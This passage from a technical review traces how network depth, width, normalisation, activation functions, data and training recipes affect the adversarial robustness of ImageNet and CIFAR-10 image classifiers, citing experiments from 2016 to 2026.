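Here J is the usual loss on the clean and attacked images, f(x) is the list of logits for image x, m is the number of image pairs in the batch, and λ is the weight of the new term. Ordinary adversarial training labels both versions of a photograph "cat" but gives the model no information that they show the same cat. The new term adds this information, which Kannan and colleagues expected to help.

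Inception v3's accuracy under attack rose to 27.9%, with clean accuracy of about 72%. ResNet-101, a larger network, reached 30.2% under attack with the same method. Under transferred attacks, however, ResNet-101 was less accurate than Inception v3 (36.0% versus 46.7%), so the comparison gives no clear evidence about the effect of size.

None of the attacks in these tests took more than ten steps. A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a residual network that Kannan and colleagues had released. At ε = 16, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of the images to the class the attacker had chosen. Plots of the loss around individual images were sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, and the attack needed more steps to succeed. Logit pairing had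 slowed the attack without removing the harmful perturbations, which is a form of gradient masking. The refutation strictly applies only to the released network, because Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures for logit pairing came from other networks, which had not been released.

Xie and Yuille later trained their own versions and found the same weakness. A ResNet-101 trained with settings close to the original ones had 38.1% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the network made little difference, but lengthening the training attack from 10 to 30 steps raised a ResNet-152's accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 3.3% to 23.0%.

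### Random target classes

These experiments, and the depth comparison that followed, measured accuracy under targeted attacks. For each image, the attacker picks one of the 999 wrong classes at random and alters the image to make the network predict that class. The image counts as correct if the network still predicts the true class.

A random-target attack is an easier test for the network than an untargeted attack, which may cause any error. Suppose an attacker can make the network classify a photograph of a Labrador as any of 50 similar classes, but as none of the other 949. An untargeted attack always succeeds. A random-target attack draws one of those 50 classes only about 5% of the time. Otherwise, it succeeds only if the image happens to cross into another wrong class on the way to the target. If all images were like this one, the same network could have 0% accuracy under the untargeted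 attack and as much as 95% under the random-target attack.

Engstrom and colleagues called robustness to targeted attacks a weaker claim than robustness to untargeted attacks. Results with random targets can be used to compare networks tested with the same attack, but they cannot be compared with results from untargeted attacks.

### Feature denoising

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, produced the first ImageNet networks that withstood long attacks of this kind. They had noticed that small changes to the pixels grow into strong noise in a network's feature maps, the grids of outputs that its filters produce. They therefore added four blocks to ResNet-152 that smooth these maps. The most effective version replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

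$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\,x_j ,$$

where f gives more weight to positions with similar features and C(x) makes the weights add up to 1. A small convolution processes the result, and the block adds it to the original features, so that the network can keep details that averaging would erase. Without the convolution, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. Without the addition, training failed.

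The training recipe contributed more to robustness than the new denoising blocks. Models trained only on adversarial images, made in batches of 4,096 by a 30-step random-target attack at ε = 16. The attack started from a random point in 80% of batches and from the clean image in the rest. Training ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, equivalent to nine months on one. Against a ten-step PGD attack, a plain ResNet-152 reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with 27.9% for logit pairing on Inception v3. A plain ResNet-101 reached 49.7%, so the extra 51 layers added 2.8 points. Against a 2,000-step attack, ResNet-152 scored 39.2% without denoising blocks and 42.6% with them.

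The experiment included two controls for capacity. One kept the convolution in the four blocks but removed the smoothing, so it had the same number of extra parameters as several of the smoothing versions. The other added four ordinary residual blocks, making the network 164 layers deep. The ordinary blocks helped somewhat, but every smoothing version beat both controls under PGD. The networks were also tested on five transferred attacks with a budget of 32, and an image counted as correct only if the network withstood all five. The plain network scored 43.1%, the blocks without smoothing 44.1%, and a smoothing version with the same number of parameters 46.2%.

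None of these additions changed clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points with standard training, but with adversarial training the best denoising version raised it from 62.3% to 65.3%. Network design thus mattered more under adversarial training, even at equal size.

### Depth from 152 to 638 layers

Xie and Yuille kept this training attack and varied only the number of residual blocks. They tested each network with random-target PGD at ε = 16, using up to 2,000 steps of size 1.

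| Layers | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 43.9% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 46.6% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 48.1% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 48.7% | 46.7% |

Robust accuracy rose with each increase in depth, by 4.5 points in total, or about 2.2 points per doubling. The paper's text lists the deepest network's clean accuracy as 68.7%, but its table lists 67.2%. The table is probably more reliable because it lists all five networks together.

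Gradient masking does not seem to explain the deeper networks' higher scores. Increasing the attack from 10 to 2,000 steps lowered the 152-layer network's score by 10.2 points and the 638-layer network's by 10.5. Nearly all of the drop occurred in the first 500 steps for both networks.

Increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raised clean accuracy under standard training by 0.5 points and robust accuracy under adversarial training by 2.4 points. Xie and Yuille concluded, mainly from this comparison, that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training. The gap is smaller in relative terms, because the adversarially trained network made far more errors to begin with. The added layers removed about 4% of its errors under attack, and about 2% of the errors made by the network with standard training.

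Clean accuracy under adversarial training rose even more, by 3.3 points between 152 and 338 layers. This matches the 2017 result on CIFAR-10, where a wider network also gained most on clean images. The gap between clean and robust accuracy widened slightly, from 19.9 points at 152 layers to 20.5 at 638.

Each row of the table represents a single network. The margin from sampling images is about ±0.4 points, which could explain some of the smaller steps but not the overall trend. Training settings had effects of similar size. Halving the batch to 2,048 images raised the 152-layer network to 43.3%, within half a point of the 200-layer network trained with the larger batch. Nobody tuned the settings separately for each depth, and doing so might change the slope somewhat.

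### Clean images and batch normalisation

The same paper reports a much larger effect unrelated to network size. Xie and Yuille used ResNet-152 throughout, starting with batches that contained both clean and attacked versions of each training image, then removing the clean versions in stages.

| Clean versions kept | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
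| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| None | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Leaving clean images out of training raised robust accuracy by 18.3 points, four times the gain from quadrupling the depth. It also lowered clean accuracy by 15.7 points, whereas extra depth improved both. The network trained without clean images did worst under a ten-step attack, so testing with that attack alone would have suggested that leaving them out reduced robustness.

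Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation. With μ and σ² for the mean and variance of a unit's outputs across the batch, its formula is

$$\tilde h = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta .$$

Here h is the unit's output, γ and β are learned constants, and c is a small number that prevents division by zero. The formula works well if all the images in a batch produce similar outputs. Suppose a unit's outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, but mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the outputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 1.66. After rescaling, the clean outputs have mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.6, and the attacked outputs have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.2. The next layer therefore has to handle two different kinds of input with one set of weights.

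Measurements inside ResNet-152 showed a difference of this kind, with larger means and variances for attacked images. To test the explanation, Xie and Yuille trained the network on both clean and attacked images, with separate normalisation statistics for each but the same convolutional filters. Using the statistics for attacked images, it scored 38.3% against a 2,000-step attack, nearly as much as a network trained on attacked images alone. Using the statistics for clean images, it reached 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly better than standard training.

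In practice, one network cannot have both advantages, because nobody knows in advance whether an image has been attacked. With the statistics for attacked images, clean accuracy was only 64.4%. Group normalisation computes the mean and variance within each image, so there is no need to choose between two sets of statistics. A ResNet-152 with group normalisation, trained on both clean and attacked images, reached 39.0% accuracy under attack and 67.5% on clean images. Its clean accuracy was about the same as the 638-layer network's, but its robust accuracy was 7.7 points lower.

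Batch normalisation causes a second mismatch. It uses the current batch's statistics during training but stored averages from training during testing, and the two can still differ after adversarial training. Training with the stored averages for the last 10 of 110 passes through the data raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%, with no extra computation. All five networks in the depth comparison used this adjustment, which improved robust accuracy more than increasing the depth from 152 to 338 layers did.

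Xie and Yuille found that clean images did no such harm at ε = 8, presumably because weaker perturbations change the statistics less. Batch normalisation may also affect robustness in other ways. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that networks with batch normalisation had lower accuracy under PGD even when trained only on clean images, so mixed batches cannot explain the difference. In four pairs of ready-made ImageNet networks, the version with batch normalisation had 8.5 to 11 points lower top-5 accuracy under attack.

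### The failure of 2016 reconsidered

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues guessed that training on iterative attacks needed much larger models. Xie and Yuille's findings suggested another possible explanation for their results, the mixing of clean and adversarial images during training. Kurakin and colleagues had used half-clean batches, batch normalisation and perturbation budgets of up to 16, the conditions in which Xie and Yuille found mixing harmful.

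Including clean images in training did more harm when the training attack was shorter. When ResNet-152 trained on both clean and attacked images, cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 10 lowered accuracy under a 2,000-step attack from 20.9% to 3.2%, and cutting it to 5 lowered accuracy to 0.0%. Without clean images, accuracy fell only from 39.2% with 30 steps to 36.8% with 10 and 35.9% with 5.

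However, mixing does not fully explain the early failures. Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152, trained on mixed batches with a ten-step attack, still scored 56.6% under ten steps of PGD. Kannan and colleagues' Inception v3, also trained on mixed batches, scored 3.9% under attacks of at most ten steps. ResNet-152 is much larger than Inception v3, so size could have played some part at ε = 16, but the two projects also used different optimisers, learning rates and test attacks.

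*Fast is better than free* provides direct evidence that a network of this size is large enough to become moderately robust at smaller budgets. The table gives the paper's full ImageNet results for ResNet-50, which is close to Inception v3 in size. It compares training using FGSM from a random start with the "free" method of 2019. Both were tested against untargeted PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

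| Training method | Budget | Clean | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | ε = 2 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12 hours |
| "Free" training | ε = 2 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52 hours |
| FGSM with a random start | ε = 4 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12 hours |
| "Free" training | ε = 4 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52 hours |

At both budgets, the obstacle in 2016 was the training recipe. The newer scores are well above those the 2016 network reached under weaker attacks, and they were obtained on a single machine with four consumer graphics cards. Two quite different training methods reached almost the same robust accuracy, so the success does not depend on a peculiarity of either one.

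### Smooth adversarial training

Changing ResNet-50's activation function improved it further. Like most image classifiers of the time, it used ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) that this jump is especially harmful in adversarial training because gradients are used both to compute the attack and to update the weights.

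"Smooth Adversarial Training" (2020) tested whether smoother gradients improve robustness by keeping ReLU in the network but using the slope of a smooth function when computing gradients. Training used single-step attacks with a random start at ε = 4, and the test used 200 steps of PGD. With ordinary ReLU gradients, ResNet-50 had 33.0% accuracy under attack. Using the smooth slope only to generate the training attacks raised this to 34.5%, using it only for the weight updates raised it to 35.8%, and using it for both raised it to 36.9%.

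Replacing ReLU altogether had a larger effect. The best replacement was SiLU, which multiplies each value x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It raised robust accuracy to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. SiLU is smooth, unlike ReLU, and also responds differently to negative values, but a smooth function that stays at zero for all negative values still reached 40.3% robust accuracy.

*Smooth Adversarial Training* also tested larger networks with each activation function, so its results can be used to check how far the benefit of size depends on the training recipe. The figures are robust accuracy at ε = 4, with the gain over ResNet-50 in brackets.

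| Network | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% |
| Three times as deep (ResNet-152) | 39.4% (+6.4) | 46.0% (+3.7) |
| Four times as wide (a ResNeXt-50) | 36.7% (+3.7) | 45.1% (+2.8) |
| Larger images, 380 pixels across | 36.9% (+3.9) | 44.1% (+1.8) |
| All three changes | 46.3% (+13.3) | 51.2% (+8.9) |

No single enlargement of the ReLU network made it perform as well as the small network with SiLU. Every enlargement also helped less with SiLU, and the gain from depth fell by more than 40%. Part of the apparent need for capacity was therefore compensation for a poor activation function, although increasing the network's size still helped substantially.

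The training losses give more direct evidence that ImageNet networks underfit. With ReLU, ResNet-50 had a final training loss of 1.22 under standard training and 2.71 under adversarial training. The wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017, by contrast, had fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly. But a lower training loss did not guarantee more robustness on ImageNet either. Training for twice as long reduced the loss to 2.62 and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

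The largest networks came from the EfficientNet family, which increases depth, width and image size together. Robust accuracy rose from 37.6% for B0, the smallest version, to 57.0% for B7, and clean accuracy rose from 65.1% to 79.8%. B7 has 66 million parameters, only slightly more than ResNet-152, but its robust accuracy was 11 points higher than that of the ResNet-152 with SiLU. Parameter count is a poor measure of the difference between the two networks because B7 processes larger images and does more arithmetic for each one.

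A still larger version, L1, was one point more accurate than B7 under attack. With longer training and stronger regularisation, it reached 58.6% under attack and 82.2% on clean images. Its clean accuracy under standard training was 84.1%, so adversarial training lowered it by 1.9 points, compared with 7.1 for ResNet-50. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' expectation that larger networks would lose less clean accuracy, although the two networks were trained with different recipes.

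ResNet-50 with SiLU scored 42.3% against untargeted attacks at ε = 4, and Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 scored 42.2% against attacks with random targets at ε = 16. The attack has to be stated because such similar scores can come from very different tests. When Xie, Tan and colleagues raised the budget for their ResNet-50 to 16, the model lost all its robustness.

On CIFAR-10, however, SiLU significantly reduced the robustness of a ResNet-18 and raised its training error by 4.1 points compared with ReLU. Some other smooth functions did help, by up to 2.3 points. The best activation function therefore depends on the dataset or the training settings.

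### The largest models, 2024 to 2026

Later ImageNet networks are larger and considerably more robust. Many are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between the patches. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong models, all trained with three-step PGD at ε = 4. Swin-L and ViT-B/16 are transformers, and the other two are convolutional networks.

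| Model | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Robustness rises with model size, but ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation than the others. The test used 1,000 images, so each figure has a margin of about ±3 points. On images built to make two of the models disagree, each of the four models matched people's choices between two classes about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. The models with higher robustness scores were therefore no closer to human judgment on these images.

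Robustness still depends on design among networks of similar size. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports that a small vision transformer was 4.3 points more robust than a ResNet-50 of similar size. The least robust network in that comparison was VGG13, at 23.1%. It is an old design with about 133 million parameters, most of them in its last few layers. Singh and colleagues found that robustness improved significantly when a few convolutions replaced the layer that cuts the image into patches.

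Larger networks can also need a stronger training attack. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest of three transformers outperformed the second largest only when its training attack used two steps instead of one. It then reached 47.6% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The biggest increase came from combining a larger network, a larger dataset and longer training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion captioned web images, and then on ImageNet. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on images only 84 pixels across, with attacks of two or three steps. The networks processed 5.12 billion of these small images, as many as in about 4,000 passes through ImageNet.

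Their largest network, ViT-g/14, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 4, which beat the previous record by 11.4 points. The next largest, ViT-H/14, had the same training data and schedule:

| Model | Approximate parameters | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 0.6 billion | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 1 billion | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The last increase in size, of more than half, added 1.2 points of robust accuracy and did not improve clean accuracy. ViT-H/14 alone would have beaten the old record by about 10 points. It is also about three times as large as Swin-L, so the results do not separate the effect of size from that of the additional data and training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026) still included both networks among the robust image encoders it compared.

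The effect of model size is also hard to isolate in models that learn from captions instead of class labels. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained such a model adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B. It classifies an image by finding the class name that fits it best, without having trained on ImageNet's labels. It reached 74.8% on clean ImageNet images and 60.0% under attack at ε = 4. The best earlier model in the comparison, an existing network given brief adversarial training on ImageNet, reached 42.5% under attack. The new model was larger, but it was also trained adversarially throughout and on a different dataset, and the comparison includes no smaller model trained the same way.

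## Wider networks and more data on CIFAR-10, 2020 onwards

On ImageNet, robustness kept rising with network size, but the data and training recipe often changed too. CIFAR-10 networks take little enough compute that researchers can train hundreds of them, so from 2020 they could vary depth, width, data and recipe separately. In 2017, making a network ten times wider had added only about two points of robust accuracy, and the later experiments help explain why. The perturbation budget is ε = 8 except where stated.

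### A grid of depths and widths

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 robust networks at DeepMind. One experiment covered wide residual networks of four depths and three widths. They trained with ten-step PGD and kept the weights that scored best on held-out images. They tested with the PGD attacks from AutoAttack and another strong attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

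Each design was trained once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. The extra images had no reliable labels, so an ordinary classifier labeled them. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, extra images | Width 15, extra images | Width 20, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
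| 28 | 50.8% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| 34 | 51.2% | 51.1% | 52.9% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 60.9% |
| 40 | 51.9% | 52.2% | 53.2% | 59.5% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| 46 | 52.0% | 52.7% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 61.1% |

The largest network has about 260 million parameters, seven times as many as the smallest. Using the largest network instead of the smallest raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points without the extra images and 2.7 points with them. Training the smallest network with the extra images raised its robust accuracy by 7.6 points, about three times as much. It was then five points more robust than the largest network trained without the extra images.

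Ten runs of the smallest network trained only on CIFAR-10 gave 50.80% ± 0.23, so some differences between neighbouring cells are probably due to chance. The figures for the smallest network are averages, while the others are the better of two runs, which slightly favours the larger networks. Neither effect is big enough to explain the overall trend. The grid includes no networks with standard training, so it cannot show that adversarial training gains more from size than standard training does.

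For the same number of parameters, added depth improved robustness more than added width. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 both have about 146 million parameters and took about five hours to train, but the deeper WRN-46-15 was more robust by 1.0 point without extra images and by 0.7 points with them.

Gowal and colleagues also changed the smallest network's training recipe one element at a time. One change was TRADES, a loss that combines the ordinary loss on clean images with a penalty for any difference between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version. Another was weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average of the weights over training.

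| Change to the WRN-28-10 run | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 51.4% |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | 51.7% |
| TRADES loss | 51.9% |
| Weight averaging, best setting | 52.3% |
| Enlargement to WRN-46-20 | 53.2% |
| 500,000 extra images | 58.4% |

The runs with extra images also used larger batches and a longer schedule. Neither change helped without the images, so the images probably account for the gain. Their quality also mattered. Gowal and colleagues made new sets from the images that a classifier most confidently assigned to each class. Robust accuracy rose from 57.3% with 200,000 of these images to 59.1% with 500,000, then fell to 58.9% with a million, presumably because the last images added were less likely to belong to any CIFAR-10 class.

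Combining TRADES, SiLU, weight averaging and a better use of the extra images raised WRN-28-10 from 58.4% to 62.8%. This made it more robust than the largest network in the grid, which scored 61.1% with the basic recipe. With the improved recipe, the biggest network, WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, reached 65.9% under AutoAttack, 3.1 points above WRN-28-10. Without extra images it reached 57.2%, only 0.3 points above WRN-34-20, which has 186 million parameters. These two gains do not show that extra data made capacity more useful, because they are measured against networks of different sizes. In the grid, increasing network size helped about as much with the extra images as without them.

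Evaluating large networks also requires strong attacks. Gowal and colleagues trained one WRN-70-16 with MART, a loss that treats misclassified images differently. Its robust accuracy was 71.1% under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under the stronger set of attacks. This 10.5-point gap is several times the total effect of network size in the grid.

### Robust overfitting

A few months earlier, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, had shown that the length of training can matter more than the width of the network. They trained a WRN-28-10 with PGD for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate after passes 100 and 150. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while its loss on attacked training images kept falling.

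In robust overfitting, a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones under the same attack. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this does not depend on a weak training attack. Overfitting rarely does comparable harm in standard training, where practitioners often train large networks for as long as they can.

Rice and colleagues then varied the width of the 28-layer network. The table compares the two widths for which they gave exact figures under ten-step PGD.

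| Network | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Loss from overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| WRN-28-20 | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 points |

Doubling the network's width added 1.4 points to the best result and 2.6 points to the final result. Stopping training at the right time added 7 or 8 points, so the narrower network at its best was well ahead of the wider one at the end of training.

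As the networks grew wider, their final error on attacked test images fell, rose for a while, and fell again from a width factor of about 5, a pattern called double descent. The lowest error reached during training kept falling with width. Greater width therefore improved robustness, but every network still lost much of its robustness when training ran too long.

The wide network in the 2017 comparison had fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly and had probably overfitted in this way, while the narrow one had less opportunity to. If so, early stopping would have helped the wide network more, and the published results underestimate the gain from tenfold widening.

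Rice and colleagues tried several common remedies, including stronger weight decay and two kinds of data augmentation. Apart from extra data, none did better than early stopping, which also brought ordinary PGD training level with TRADES. Adding 500,000 automatically labelled images and stopping early raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from about 53% to 59.8%. WRN-28-20, a network more than ten times as large, reached 58.2% without the extra images.

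The activation function also changes how much width a network needs. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found double descent with ReLU but not with SiLU. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 performed as well as a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, which would have roughly 14 times as many weights at the same depth. SiLU's advantage disappeared at large widths, where the final error with ReLU was as low as the best error with SiLU.

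### Correct images and stable images

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies the clean version correctly and no permitted perturbation changes its answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these two requirements separately in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They defined perturbation stability as the share of images whose prediction stays the same under attack, whether or not it is correct. Like the 2016 ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, stability is perfect for a network that gives every image the same label.

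They split the training objective in the same way:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second is the extra loss that an attacker can cause, multiplied by a weight λ. Setting λ = 1 cancels the clean losses and leaves ordinary adversarial training. Setting λ = 0.5 gives the equal mixture of losses on clean and attacked images from the maxout experiment. TRADES uses a similar split but measures the change in the predicted probabilities instead of the change in the loss.

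Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and tested them with 20-step PGD. The table's last column, calculated from their averages over three runs, gives the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack. The last three rows use the value of λ that gave each width its highest robust accuracy.

| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Stable share of correct images |
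|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 62.7% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 63.8% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 65.1% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 68.6% |

With λ fixed at 6, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower stability, and robust accuracy did not improve from width 5 to width 10. Wu and colleagues attributed both changes to width and concluded that wider networks need a larger λ. The best λ did rise with width, and when each network used its own best λ, width 10 beat width 5 by 0.8 points.

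Stability fell partly because the wider networks made fewer mistakes. An attack that raises the loss on the true label is unlikely to change an answer that is already wrong, so misclassified images tend to be stable. About 22% of the images were stable but wrong for the narrowest network, compared with 13% for the widest. Among correctly classified images, the stable share was slightly higher at widths 5 and 10 than at width 1. At λ = 6, the width-10 network scored lower than the width-5 network under PGD but between 0.5 and 0.9 points higher under three other attacks.

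The evidence that width reduces stability is stronger for ordinary adversarial training. At λ = 1, the share of correctly classified images that were stable fell from 62% at width 1 to 59% at width 10. Robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, from 48.0% to 50.1%, the same gain that tenfold widening produced in 2017. At λ = 2, the gain was 8.3 points, from 47.4% to 55.8%. Even with the best λ for each width, the gain was 6.5 points. The benefit of a wide network therefore depends strongly on the balance between the two terms, and ordinary adversarial training puts too little weight on stability for wide networks.

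Wu and colleagues attributed the effect to how steeply the loss can change near an image. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of perturbation, an attacker with budget ε can raise it by at most εK. For very wide, fully connected networks, they proved an upper bound on this slope that grows with the square root of the width. The bound alone does not show that actual slopes grow, but their estimates of the slope during training were generally larger for wider networks.

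Width adjusted regularization avoids a long search for λ on a large network. The researcher tunes λ on a thin network and records the final ratio of the clean loss to the attack term. While the wide network trains, the method adjusts λ to hold this ratio, raising λ when the attack term is too large and lowering it when the term is too small. For WRN-34-10, the method settled at λ = 16.4 and reached 56.5% accuracy under PGD in 50 hours of GPU time. A manual search took 192 hours and reached 56.4%.

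Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-10 scored 54.7% with this method, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES network of the same size. With extra training images, doubling the width of WRN-28-10 raised its score from 60.0% to 61.8%. Wider networks still helped when training was adjusted for their width.

### Where the capacity sits

A wide residual network has three stages. From one stage to the next, the image resolution halves and the number of filters doubles, so most of the weights are in the last stage. In WRN-34-10, that stage holds about three-quarters of the 46 million weights. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked whether those weights are as useful for robustness as the ones in earlier stages.

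One study varied the number of residual blocks in each of a network's three stages among 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and trained all 125 combinations with ten-step PGD. The standard design, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th under 20-step PGD, with an accuracy of about 52%. The best design had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It reached about 54% with half as many parameters as the standard network.

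Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and robustness scores differed by up to six points among networks with about 20 million. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages of the standard design reduced robustness, while removing them from the last stage improved it. Narrowing the last stage also helped, but deleting it lowered robustness by about two points.

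Huang and colleagues settled on a design that keeps the standard width in the first two stages and cuts the last to 40% of it. They then scaled all three stages together:

| Scale of all widths | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 1 | 17.1 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 1.5 | 38.3 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
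| 2 | 68.1 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

Larger versions were more robust, but the gains soon shrank. The first fourfold increase in parameters added 3.2 points, and the next sixteenfold increase added 1.3. The version with 4.3 million parameters did better than the standard WRN-34-10, which is more than ten times as large.

These results have some selection bias because the researchers ranked the 125 designs on the test images, so the best one was partly lucky. They also compared the largest redesigned network with a standard WRN-34-12 of nearly the same size, using the best weights from each run. With ordinary adversarial training, the new design's lead shrank from 2.3 points under PGD to 0.9 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. With TRADES it led by 1.6 points under AutoAttack, and with 500,000 extra images by 0.6.

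Applying the same rule to three other kinds of network reduced their parameters and slightly raised their robustness. *RobArch* (2023) found that networks with four stages were also more robust when depth increased from stage to stage and then dropped sharply in the last one. Enlarging every stage together puts most of the new weights where they help least, so experiments that do this may underestimate how much well-placed capacity can improve robustness.

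### Scaling laws for size and data

By 2023 the most robust CIFAR-10 networks trained on tens of millions of synthetic images from generative models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used such images to measure the effects of network size and data together. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million images. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once.

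The synthetic images came from seven generators with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID compares the statistics of synthetic and real images after a trained classifier has processed them. Lower is better, and 0 would be a perfect match. All the networks used SiLU activations and were trained with ten-step PGD, the TRADES loss and weight averaging.

For perfect images, their main formula predicts the test loss as

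$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss caused by a network that is too small, and the second is the loss caused by too little data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs.

For imperfect images, B and E become

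$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon},$$

where ζ and ϵ are two more fitted constants (this ϵ has nothing to do with the perturbation budget). Poor images therefore affect both the loss that more data can remove and the loss that no amount of data can remove. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with images from four generators, and it also predicted the losses for two others.

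Training computation is proportional to N × D, at about 7,822 operations per parameter and image. With a fixed budget, a larger network must therefore see fewer images. Substituting this constraint into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives the best choice:

$$N^* \propto C^{a}, \quad D^* \propto C^{b}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \quad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

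where C is the amount of computation. At this optimum the size term and the data term are in the ratio β to α, so they are about equal when the exponents are.

An example with invented numbers shows how a smaller network can do better. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a training run has a size term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.20. Cutting the network to a quarter of its size doubles the size term to 0.10. The same computation now covers four times as many images, which halves the data term to 0.10. The total falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

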